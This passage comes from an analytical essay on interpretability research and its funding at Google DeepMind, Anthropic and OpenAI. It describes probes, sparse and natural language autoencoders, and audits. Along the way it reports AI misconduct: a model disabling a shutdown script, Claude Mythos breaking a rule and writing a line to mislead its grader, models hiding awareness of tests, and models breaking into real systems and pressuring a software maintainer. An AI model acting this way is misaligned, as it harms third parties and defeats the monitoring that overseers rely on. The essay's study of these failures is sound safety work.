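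One reason is that the autoencoders lose information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether better autoencoders would solve the problem, since harmful intent may not be a combination of a few basic concepts.

The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. While looking through the autoencoders' features, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. A linear probe could have relied on this difference and then failed on other data. The team removed the flaw from the data before the comparison, so the probe that beat the autoencoders had benefited from them. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025)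 found such flaws about as well with simpler methods.

That parallel study also tested sparse autoencoders as classifiers and found no clear advantage over simple alternatives. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong competing method. However, Smith and colleagues mention an Anthropic experiment on detecting biological misuse in which sparse autoencoders performed slightly better.

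Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of their own result and other groups' failures on related tasks. They wrote that their result alone would not have been enough to change course, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in the method. They still planned to use it to investigate strange behaviour, where nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

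DeepMind could have learned much of this more cheaply. The main test used one layer of one model, and storing 8 billion tokens of activations for one place in one layer takes about 0.5% of the space that Gemma Scope took. But Lieberum and colleagues wanted autoencoders on every layer so that researchers could trace a computation through a whole model, and a one-layer pilot would have revealed little about that use.

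### Choosing projects by their results

The team announced a broader change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would work on whatever seemed most important for making AGI go well, with or without interpretability tools. Its members were disappointed with their own and others' progress on reverse-engineering. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as detecting when someone is testing them.

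Projects now need a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, one group of researchers can train a model to pursue an aim, and a second group, which isn't told the aim, can try to discover it. The team regularly asks how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal, because a lie detector that responds only to open admissions could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

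The team picks problems where its experience with model internals, or with long investigations of odd behaviour, gives it a comparative advantage over other safety researchers. If better training data would solve a problem, interpretability researchers have no special reason to take it on.

Researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed exploratory period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task to confirm that they have found something. If they can't find one, the post recommends dropping the idea or extending the period once. The team believes it would have made much faster progress on sparse autoencoders if it had used proxy tasks from the start.

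Researchers also start with the methods that take the least work. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini complied every time. Examining its activations would have taken far more work and turned out to be unnecessary. The research group Palisade later found that the same fix did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models. Nanda's team could not investigate why because those models are closed.

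### What Google got

By January 2026 Google had put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Instead of using a probe, a company can have a second language model read every request, but this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe avoids most of that cost by reusing activations that Gemini computes anyway. The best probes monitored requests about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

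Long prompts were the main difficulty. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. If somebody hides a 50-token request for malware in a 100,000-token prompt, the request makes up only 0.05% of the tokens being averaged. Training on long prompts would have helped, but it raised the cost more than tenfold. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines its scores. One version uses the highest-scoring tokens, and another uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

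They also combined probes with a language model. The system allows requests with very low probe scores, treats those with very high scores as attacks, and sends only the uncertain cases to the language model. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The team gave the most weight to false alarms when setting the thresholds. Many harmless requests from programmers and security staff look like attacks, and refusing them would impose a performance tax on legitimate customers.

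The probes give Google a cheaper safeguard against ordinary misuse, which lowers the alignment tax on monitoring. They did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one works.

It is debatable whether this counts as a return on interpretability. Nanda's team classifies misuse probes as a use of model internals rather than as mechanistic interpretability, because the probes detect misuse without explaining how the model works. Linear probes also predate the recent work on sparse autoencoders. Google benefited here mainly from having people on its interpretability team who knew how to work with activations.

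Those people have also been useful elsewhere. They read through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, looking for strange behaviour, and found some signs that the model had detected it was in a test. They also found what they call model frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". Google briefly discussed the findings in the model's safety report.

The decision of March 2025 changed what the team studied, but Google kept paying for sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers every size of the Gemma 3 family up to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as the first version, and training over a trillion parameters. In the accompanying technical paper, also called *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they are less excited about inventing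 new kinds of sparse autoencoder. They hope researchers will use the existing kinds to debug strange behaviour and to trace computations that run through many layers.

### The case against the whole field

Two months after the negative results, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the problems extended well beyond sparse autoencoders. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. According to the newsletter edition of their article, DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability as a whole, while the edition on the AI Frontiers website mentions only sparse autoencoders. The website edition was correct at the time, though the newsletter's broader claim was nearly true by December.

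Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a series of methods that looked good at first:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision. In 2020 researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random numbers.
- In 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern. On a different dataset the pattern vanished.
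- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performed one task. The parts it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" despite years of work and millions of dollars.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that the goal is achievable. A frontier model's parameters fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. Compressing the model that far would leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They think AI researchers should start from large-scale patterns, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. They recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability and favour representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons.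 Hendrycks has worked on that method, so he has a stake in the comparison.

Their history is good evidence that interpretability researchers have often accepted explanations too soon, but weaker evidence about whether the research was worth the money. Even after a run of failures, the spending could be justified if one success would be valuable enough, and millions of dollars over more than a decade is a small sum for the AI industry.

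The compression argument is strongest against a complete explanation of a model, but somebody investigating a single failure needs to explain only that failure. Even this may be hard, because something elsewhere in the model could invalidate the explanation, and ruling that out might require understanding the rest of the model.

A linear probe reads a pattern across a whole layer without explaining the parts. This is close to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, so Google's probes do not refute their view. Discoveries nobody was looking for are better evidence against it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results mostly concern known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding unknown ones. Nanda now largely agrees. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability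 research* that the number of success stories was rising fast.

One of the clearest results came a year after the Hendrycks and Hiscott article. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated a model's activations into ordinary sentences. AI agents with this tool beat the alternatives on a benchmark where they have to find out what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. By then, interpretability research had produced some return. But this method does not reverse-engineer a model either, and complete reverse-engineering has still had no comparable success on a frontier model.

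### Whether two weeks is long enough

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up on reverse-engineering too early. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from outside to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see everything at once, including mistaken assumptions that no test would have checked. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Understanding how models work is more likely to carry over to AGI than a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands, which might fail without warning.

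Gao disputes the idea that such research lacks feedback. In 2022 the best explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, each with 64 channels. His group can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in small models trained to be easier to read. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, which he takes to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure. For someone deciding on a budget, it also means that nobody knows how far away the payoff is. Gao says that full understanding may be impossible.

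*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the pragmatic turn with a story about Venice. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, a practical product that changed many lives. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into a better telescope, and the Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope made it possible to spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where nobody expected a practical return, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

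The story also partly supports the pragmatists. Galileo relied on glass that craftsmen had perfected for paying customers, and one of Bau's readers pointed out that he was hoping to inform an existing scientific debate, not idly looking around. But it is hard to see what the glassmakers of Murano gained from the discovery of Jupiter's moons. If they had been paying for his research, they would have had good reason to keep him on practical uses of the telescope, such as looking at ships.

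Under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and certainly not within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda's team accepts that time limits might prevent breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. But the team thinks the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most.

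Their own post describes a project that a strict time limit might have harmed. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a pattern in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and could then set themselves measurable tasks. The post says the project might have failed if they had looked for such tasks at the start. It also suggests that Lindsey's group can explore more freely because it gets early access to new models, where there is more to find.

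In its post, the team says it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five, because it thinks AGI could arrive that soon. Someone who expects AGI much later has less reason to accept these time limits. There is little evidence that commercial pressure explains the hurry. The team says it does not have to prove itself useful to Google and has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. Employees might say so in any case, but giving away Gemma Scope 2 fits the claim better than it fits a search for quick profits.

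Commercial incentives may have more influence on which results a company uses. A probe saves Google money every time it replaces a check by a second language model. Once published, research on full reverse-engineering would help Google's rivals as much as Google, so it suits public or charitable funding better than a company's budget. OpenAI has nevertheless funded some of it through Gao's group.

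## Anthropic: interpretability as a company goal and a selling point

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He considered the research important and also expected Anthropic to profit from it, so the company should have as much reason as any large lab to pay for it.

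### Amodei's argument

Interpretability was part of Anthropic's plans from the start. Chris Olah, one of the founders, had already worked on it at Google and OpenAI. In 2021 the company began applying it to language models, about two years before it had a product. By 2025 its researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

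Amodei compares the tool he hopes for to an MRI scan. Researchers would scan a finished model and very probably find its flaws, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. They would then adjust its training and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" on having such a tool within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The company's 2027 goal was therefore some years ahead of his forecast for the mature tool. The goal is also hard to check, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can say what share researchers have detected.

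The commercial argument concerns customers who can't use AI because nobody can explain its decisions or put limits on its errors. Amodei's example is mortgage lenders, who are legally required to explain their decisions. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage" in such industries, and that competitors who didn't want this should invest more in interpretability themselves. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability startups, including Goodfire.

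Amodei was in effect giving his rivals a commercial reason to do research that mostly benefits society. If he is right, interpretability is an alignment windfall, and companies will fund much of it in order to compete. He thought it was too early for governments to require inspections of models and preferred disclosure rules, but Anthropic has since concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough.

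Anthropic weakens its threat to rivals by giving away many of its tools, since a unique advantage lasts only while competitors lack them. In May 2026 it released the code for natural language autoencoders, its most successful recent method. In October it released code for the J++ lens, a much simpler tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A competitor that ignored Amodei's advice in 2025 could have copied both for free, though it would still have lacked Anthropic's experience in using them, which may be worth more than the code.

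### What Anthropic spends

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research compute in one week of July 2026, and research led by AI systems took about 12%. The two categories could overlap, since an AI system can also lead safety research.

If interpretability counts as safety work, it received at most 6% of research compute that week. That is close to the 5% that Gan assumed in his model of racing labs, but it is a poor guide to how seriously a company takes interpretability. People are the scarcest input, and a large team that mostly trains linear probes would use little compute. The week may also have been unusual.

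Anthropic expects its measurements to change if the leading labs agree to slow down together. This fits the economic models, in which a lab that would spend more on safety as part of a group has little reason to do so alone. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements. That would help, because a company that decides for itself which projects count as safety has an incentive to count too many.

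According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, the company doesn't have to maximise profit. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. On most other matters, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't close the interpretability team even by a unanimous vote.

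The prospectus may still show which costs the company wants investors to notice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its willingness to accept real costs for safety. He reports that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also calculates that Anthropic still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised. A lack of money therefore does not limit its spending on interpretability. Researchers and computing capacity are scarcer, and Anthropic can also use both to make Claude more capable.

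In the same week, Amodei gave his own account of what safety had cost. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had published a list of the company's recent failings, including its decision to drop earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied with a list of things that had been good for safety and commercially costly. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they included:

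- strict filters on biology questions;
- a delay to the Mythos model;
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China;
- support for California's AI safety law;
- a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

Interpretability is absent from that summary. The filters impose a performance tax, the delay imposed a time-to-deployment tax, and the refusal to sell gives up revenue directly. Interpretability imposes mainly a development tax, which Anthropic's chief executive apparently doesn't consider a sacrifice for a company of its size. The research may be cheap by the company's standards, or he may expect it to pay for itself. In either case, Anthropic's support for interpretability is little evidence of whether it would pay for the research if the cost were high.

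### Turning activations into sentences

The clearest return so far is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features.

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The researchers leave one unchanged and record its activations. They train another, the verbalizer, to take a single activation h and write a description of it. They train the last, the reconstructor, to read only that description and produce an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces the average value of

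‖h − ĥ‖²

so the verbalizer earns a better score when its description contains what the reconstructor needs. Nobody has to tell it what the activation means, which is fortunate, because nobody knows.

The formula doesn't reward readable descriptions, so the two models could have developed a private code. In some early experiments, the text became nonsense while the score went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on readable summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. They measured how much of the variation in activations the reconstructor recovered, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training. It fell only slightly when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them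 into French, which suggests that the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. Before the model wrote anything, the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes to the other rhymes, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house".

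The descriptions are often wrong in detail. One attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that contained nothing of the kind. The general theme of a description is more reliable than its specific claims, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers established these rules by checking claims about the text the model had read. They cannot check claims about the model's reasoning the same way, and investigators most want to rely on those claims.

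A natural language autoencoder also leaves unexplained how a model arrives at an answer, because it only describes what one activation seems to contain. The verbalizer that writes the description is itself a language model that nobody fully understands. Anthropic got its most useful tool by partly giving up on trying to reverse-engineer the model.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool while it was deciding whether to release Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model began to write in it, and sometimes before the question offered any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they then found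 such data.

In another case, the auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. This could have pointed to a more serious problem, since a model that misreports what its tools return is hard to supervise. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so the researchers judged that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate technique, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer, also supported the conclusion that the model had worked out the answer early.

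A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying example. The instructions for a programming task prohibited macros, a kind of shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output contained no explanation, but the descriptions mentioned a grader and characterized the line as a way to mislead the grader.

The auditors also measured how often Claude recognised a test. A model that behaves well only because it has detected a test may behave differently in use, so undetected awareness makes every other safety result less trustworthy. The auditors took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any token mentioned an evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while programming,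 although the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

These percentages are useful for comparisons but not as absolute measurements, because sampling more tokens would have raised them. When the researchers rewrote the test questions to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed about the same, as it should if it tracks awareness. The measure did badly on one test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model mentioned its suspicions in writing more often than the tool detected them, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to find a short remark in a very long response.

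The Russian answers are a good example of an alignment windfall, since a chatbot that switches languages at random annoys customers whether or not it is dangerous. Measuring test awareness, by contrast, doesn't make Claude more useful, and a bad result casts doubt on the company's own safety claims. Anthropic measured it anyway and published the numbers, which is some evidence that it will pay for findings it can't sell.

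### How often the tool finds a hidden aim

A successful audit of a real model is hard to score, because nobody knows what the auditors missed. The researchers therefore also tested the tool on a model with a flaw they had planted.

They started with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other Anthropic researchers had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models used for RLHF, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the single cause of the odd behaviour, which was that the model had learned about the biases and was exploiting them.

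Agents with no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder. They won less than 3% of the time without the autoencoder, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, which matches Google DeepMind's experience.

The advantage disappeared when agents could search the collection of text that contained the invented study. They usually found the study by searching for terms like "reward model", and the autoencoder was of no further use. Ordinary search is far cheaper than reading activations. Anthropic responds that real misalignment might come from very rare data or from no particular data at all, in which case there would be nothing to search for.

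A success rate of 12–15% means that the agent failed at least 85% of the time to find a deliberately planted flaw. Repeating the investigation would help. If every attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, five attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. But the attempts probably fail for some of the same reasons, and the company would have to recognise the one correct report among five. The choice of layer also mattered, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but never the idea that connected them. The method is a real improvement on earlier tools but still falls well short of reliably detecting most problems.

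Cost is the other limitation. For Gemma 3, Google's open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training the tool took a day and a half on 16 processors. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, those 576 hours would cost about $1,700, which almost any company could afford. Training it for a frontier model would cost much more, and using the tool is expensive even after training. The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes and writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a response would take roughly 500 times as much computation as writing the response. To keep the extra cost below the 10% that Leike thought might drive customers away, a company could read only about one token in 5,000.

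### Investigating attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The contractor that built the tests had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

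Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, not activations. It eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple scan to flag 9.2 million with signs of internet access and then having Claude review those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. An interpretability tool that needs hundreds of tokens to describe each activation could not have done this search.

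Such tools might help explain why the models did it. If a model's activations contained no sign that the target was real, the attack mostly shows that the test was badly built, and the remedy is better security. If they did contain such signs and the model carried on, the remedy has to include changing how Anthropic trains it. The model's written reasoning may not settle the matter, because the Opus 4.6 audit showed that a model can represent something without writing it down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both a failure of operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

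The company has an interest in the answer. One item on Calvin's list was a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, attributing the incidents to the configuration error rather than to misaligned goals. A lab that can look inside its own model has more evidence than anyone else about what went wrong, and it chooses which of that evidence to publish.

In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, so what followed could not be blamed on a configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Among other things, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts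 to pressure its maintainer.

The institute learned something about the cause by changing only the prompt, without examining any activations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, which is strong evidence against the theory that the model attacked only because it believed the target was simulated. Google DeepMind's team had explained its shutdown puzzle in much the same way. Interpretability is most valuable for the questions that remain after researchers have tried changing the prompt.

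### The change of priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on reverse-engineering whole neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team had shifted over the previous year to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was having success translating activations into text. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

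One of Lindsey's reasons concerns monitorability, or how reliably people can detect misbehaviour from what they can see. Reading a model's chain of thought is currently usually the easiest way to find out what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The day before, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) had also warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

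If this continues, the economic case for interpretability will improve even if its methods don't get better. In the invented example of the $10m programme, a lab that bore a quarter of the harm would pay for ordinary testing before interpretability, because testing had an 80% chance of working. If that chance fell to 40%, the two would be worth the same, and below that the lab would pay for interpretability first.

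The other reasons are more immediate. The incidents created demand for people who could investigate a model's behaviour and explain it to the public, and Lindsey writes that the team has invested heavily in this work. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so developers can't assume that what a model learns in one situation will carry over to another.

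Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. The method of May 2026 is expensive, so these monitors presumably read a small sample of activations or use something much cheaper. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A tool that can't yet serve as the main defence does not reliably detect most problems, so the company had not met its goal when Lindsey wrote this. Amodei's deadline was then either four weeks or almost thirteen months away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the beginning or the end of the year.

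### Mission or business

Anthropic may keep funding interpretability research because its leaders think it is necessary for safe AI, or because it helps the company sell Claude.

The early history suggests that Anthropic pursued interpretability out of conviction, because the research began when there was nothing to sell. The decision to publish working code points the same way, although openness also helps to attract researchers and improves the company's reputation with governments and customers. The strongest evidence is probably the research on models' awareness of being tested, which gave Anthropic's critics a reason to trust its safety tests less.

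Amodei expected interpretability to win customers who need explanations, such as mortgage lenders, but its best-documented uses are inside Anthropic, where it helps find faulty training data, audit new models and investigate accidents. A natural language autoencoder would be a risky way to explain a decision to a rejected borrower because it invents details. The commercial benefit to Anthropic has been closer to quality control. This is worth money, though customers notice only that the model makes fewer strange mistakes.

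Monitoring may be easier to sell than explanations. Businesses with confidential data often want an AI company to keep no record of their conversations, while the company wants to check them for misuse. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring. A probe suits this service because it can score activations while the model is working and then discard them. Selling such a service would give Anthropic a steady reason to improve probes that need little compute, but much less reason to pursue a complete understanding of its models.

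Disappointment with reverse-engineering explains Anthropic's change of priorities, and a similar one at Google DeepMind, better than pressure from investors does. The commercial account fits some of the facts, since the change came about five weeks after Anthropic filed its prospectus and an impatient investor would ask for research that pays off within 18 months. But Lindsey describes a shift that took place over the whole previous year, and the results he wants are safer models, not higher sales. Google DeepMind's team made nearly the same choice while reporting that it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. Anthropic's team has also kept some basic research, on how models represent what they are doing and how training generalises.

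If Anthropic funds interpretability out of conviction, the listing should change little as long as the founders stay, because they and the trust can outvote everyone else. However, Mowshowitz expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks like a competent governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. A listing also makes it easier for employees to sell their shares and leave, so the team could shrink even if nobody cuts its budget.

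If business sustains interpretability research, investors have little reason to attack a team that costs so little compared with Anthropic's spending on computing power. They are more likely to object when a finding delays a launch or leads to restrictions that customers dislike, but a finding that changes nothing does little for safety. Public shareholders may also want a credible explanation after every serious incident, which would increase the demand for investigators. But they can sue if the share price falls, so Anthropic's lawyers may prefer to keep an unflattering description of what Claude was "thinking" private.

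## OpenAI: a compute pledge, the price of readable models and the Goodfire talks

Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that safety work used in one past week, whereas OpenAI promised a share in advance. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate to this problem 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later.

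### The terms of the pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had distinguished the three alignment taxes about six months earlier. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. As one of the checks on this system, automated interpretability tools would search its internals for signs of trouble.

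In the announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" fixed the amount at a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the pledge would not grow with the company. For example, if a company has secured 100 units of compute, it pledges 20 of them to safety. If it then uses 50 units in the first year and doubles its use each year, those 20 units are less than 3% of the 750 it uses over four years.

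The pledge also didn't specify a schedule. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have used almost none of the promised compute by May 2024 without breaking the pledge.

The announcement also didn't clearly promise the compute to the new team. OpenAI described the team as its main research bet but dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, to which it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted a good deal of work it was going to do anyway toward the 20%.

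### What the team received

According to Kahn (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised. OpenAI revised its processor budget every quarter, and managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between revisions. The team of about 25 people still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

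Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and wrote that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This is a reasonable position on research priorities, and it suggests that the dispute was partly about which safety work to fund, but it does not explain what happened to the 20%.

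Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy with the company, but there were several, and their account fits what Leike wrote under his own name. They disagreed mainly about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman, who soon returned. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

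The episode is good evidence about promised budgets but weaker evidence about interpretability in particular, because the team wanted most of its compute for other things. A company gives up very little on the day it makes a four-year promise, but each quarter afterwards its managers have to choose between the safety team and a product that could use the same processors and bring in revenue at once. Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to the compute or could see how much the team was using. Employees could see it, but staff who left had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was changing its exit paperwork.

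A pledge that outsiders could enforce would state an amount of processor time for each quarter, define which projects count, give an auditor access to the usage records, and set a penalty for a shortfall. The 2023 pledge included none of these terms. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measurements, which would provide the auditor, but its 6% figure describes past spending and is not a commitment.

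### GPT-4 through an autoencoder

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about how much performance a model loses when it is made readable. In June 2024, a few weeks after the team's dissolution, several of its former members published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. To test how much the autoencoder missed, they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

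If the original training had cost $100m, the version researchers could read would have performed like a $10m model. Users would notice a smaller loss than this comparison suggests, because predictions improve slowly as compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's prediction error falls roughly as C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. If that held for GPT-4, a tenfold cut in compute would raise the error by about 12%, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12.

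Customers lost no performance, because researchers can run the autoencoder beside the real model. The tenfold figure is more useful as a measure of how much of GPT-4's computation the 16 million features missed.

### Models built to be readable

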